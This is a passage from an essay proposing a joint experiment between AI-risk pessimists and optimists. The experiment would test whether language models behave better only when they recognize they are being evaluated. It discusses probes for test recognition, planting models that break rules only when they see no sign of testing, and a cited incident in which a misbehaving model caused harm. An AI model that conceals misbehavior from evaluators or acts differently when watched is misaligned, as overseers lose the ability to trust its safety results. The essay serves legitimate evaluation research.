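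A university group or a government institute could run the trials, with graders who do not know which version of a scenario they are looking at. Neither side of the dispute should run them, nor should the model's developer, which has a commercial interest in showing that its training works. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that any team can run an open-ended evaluation without bias, and recommend including people with different views and stating everyone's position openly.

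The team also needs access to the model from before safety training and, ideally, to its internal activity. If the model is closed, only its developer can provide these. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published joint safety research in August 2025, so there is some precedent for cooperation, but outsiders cannot count on it. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited what Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research.

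The main test should use an open-weight model whose developer has released versions from different stages of training. The team could repeat the test on a leading closed model if a company agreed, in writing, not to block publication. Pessimists might object that the open model is too weak to hide anything, and optimists might object that its safety training is poor. Both sides should raise these objections at the start, when the team can still choose a different model.

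### Checking the measure before the test

Deciding whether a model has recognized a test is the hardest part. The team could look for remarks in the model's reasoning, ask it afterward, or train a probe, a simple program that looks for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. Remarks alone are not enough, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models given further training on documents about how evaluations work scored better on safety benchmarks without mentioning that they were being tested.

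If the model secretly recognizes half of the supposedly unrecognized tests, the pessimists' predicted rate falls from 6 to 4 percent. If it recognizes 90 percent, the rate falls to 2.4 percent, which is almost what the optimists predict. The two sides should agree on a limit for the share of these tests the model recognizes, perhaps 10 percent, above which the experiment does not count. Kirgis and colleagues consider hiding an evaluation "increasingly infeasible" with capable models, so a real project might well fail to meet this limit.

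*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that could serve as a pilot for the joint test. One team trained two similar models, one on harmless data only and one on data that included a hidden harmful behavior. A second team, which knew little or nothing about the behavior, tried to work out which model had it. In the joint test, one team would train some models to break rules only when they see no sign of being tested, and another would try to identify those models with the agreed measure.

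If the measure classified 50 such models without a mistake, its true error rate would probably be below 6 percent; with 150 models, it would probably be below about 2 percent. Cutting the chance of a reversed answer from 10 percent to 2 would increase the likelihood ratio from 9 to 49, and finding a difference would then raise the optimist's probability to 72 percent instead of 32. Participants should still trust the measure less than the pilot results suggest, because a planted behavior may be easier to detect than one that arose by itself.

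A model might also misbehave because it thinks researchers want it to, as *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes. That would add violations in the tests it recognizes and could hide a real difference. The team could check for this by varying whether the signs of a test suggest that researchers want good or bad behavior.

Pilots also reveal more ordinary problems. In a CRUX pilot, GPT-5.3 Codex could not use the team's software effectively, and the team switched to Claude Opus 4.8. But either side could use changes made after a pilot to steer the result. Both sides should therefore approve every change and leave the pilot data out of the final analysis. They should also list what they tried, as Vaccaro recommends.

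### Written updates and rules for surprises

Before the main test, each participant writes down their current probability for the disputed claim, the chance of each test outcome, and the probability they would give the claim after each outcome. The arbiter can check that each person's numbers are consistent, as the researchers did in the 2023 project. In a similar exercise, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely rapid AI acceleration would be, given several hypothetical evaluation results.

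The written updates should also cover results that neither side predicts. If the model breaks the rules in 8 percent of trials in both conditions, the training did not work, so the test can't show why training works. If there are almost no violations in either condition, the scenarios gave the model too little reason to break the rules. If violations are more common when the model recognizes that it is being tested, it may be doing what it thinks the researchers want. In these cases, the participants could agree to leave their probabilities unchanged and let each side propose one further experiment, as Kahneman's protocol allows.

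*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration, so the participants would have to commit themselves to their predictions. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), which reports an experiment on networks of language models, describes a simple way to do this by saving predictions in dated files, including a table of what three rival hypotheses implied, and recording each file's hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code.

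That team kept the records itself, which might not satisfy an opponent. In a joint project, both sides and an outside registry should hold copies of the hash. Hashes would also let the team register its scenarios without revealing them. If it published the scenarios beforehand, developers might accidentally train the next model on them, and the model could learn to recognize the test.

### Models that change during the study

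A side that dislikes the result of a joint test can always say that the newest model is different. Cogitate took seven years from planning to publication, and few of today's AI models will still be in use in seven years. Even a quick project can fall behind. When Kirgis and colleagues published their results on Opus 4.8 in August 2026, they were already planning follow-ups with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

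An open-weight model solves part of this problem because anyone can keep a copy. For a closed model, the developer would have to promise to keep the tested version available until other researchers had checked the work. The team could also register a rerun on whichever model leads on a chosen date, with predictions from both sides. The disputed claim should be about a method of safety training, because a claim about one product no longer applies once that product is retired.

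Security is another obstacle because a misbehaving model can do more harm in a more realistic test, as the July 2026 incident showed. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations afterward. The institute resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time. The joint test should use simulated people and minor violations, but restrictions like these may also help a model recognize that it is in a test.

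### Objections

The most serious objection is that results on current models may not carry over to stronger ones. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine Claude agents that found a nearly perfect solution to one alignment problem in the laboratory. The solution produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a production model. But Anthropic reported in August 2026 that fixes for several other failures carried over to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

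A factor of 4.7 is small compared with the advances that worry pessimists. The team could run the test on models of several sizes and ask both sides to predict the trend. Pessimists who think that more capable models hide more should expect the difference to grow with size, and would have to explain why if it shrank. But no trend in today's models can show what a superintelligence would do. For that part of the dispute, opponents might do better with a method such as the one in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), which offers a template for questions that experiments cannot easily settle.

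Public commitments might also harden people's positions. When Conjecture, an AI safety company, invited people to debate AI risk in public, a commenter objected that the pressure to look good works against finding the truth. A public promise to concede could have the same effect. But stating opposing views in advance does not always entrench them. In the study of minority faces by Mellers and colleagues, the two camps moved closer together after seeing the results.

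Participants could give the arbiter sealed written updates, to be opened with the results. They would not have to defend a public position for months, and reporting a move from 5 to 32 percent is easier than announcing defeat. The updates should be published with names, because an anonymous change of mind would persuade few followers and nobody could hold its author to it later.

Finally, the project might reveal too little to justify the time and money spent on it. If the median hours are typical, participants in the 2023 project spent a total of about 1,200 hours, and the groups disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start. The CRUX team spent over 100 hours reading logs from its study of two papers. Running the joint test might be cheap. Testing two versions of the model on 1,000 scenarios, each in two versions, would take 4,000 runs, or $20,000 at $5 a run. Most of the expense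 would be months of skilled people's time.

The team can limit that expense by stopping after the pilot if the measure cannot identify the planted models. The result would also be useful to people outside the two camps, whether or not any participant changes their mind. Developers and governments already use tests to judge whether models are safe, and they need to know how much better a model behaves when it recognizes a test.

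Collecting predictions for experiments that someone is going to run anyway would take much less work. A panel of 15 people working on alignment agreed to answer the questions in *Community polls on alignment controversies II*. A similar panel, chosen from both camps, could spend an hour forecasting the results of UK AISI's next set of replays and writing down what each result would mean. The panelists would have no say in the design, so they could still reject it afterward, but they could not claim to have expected a result they had not forecast.
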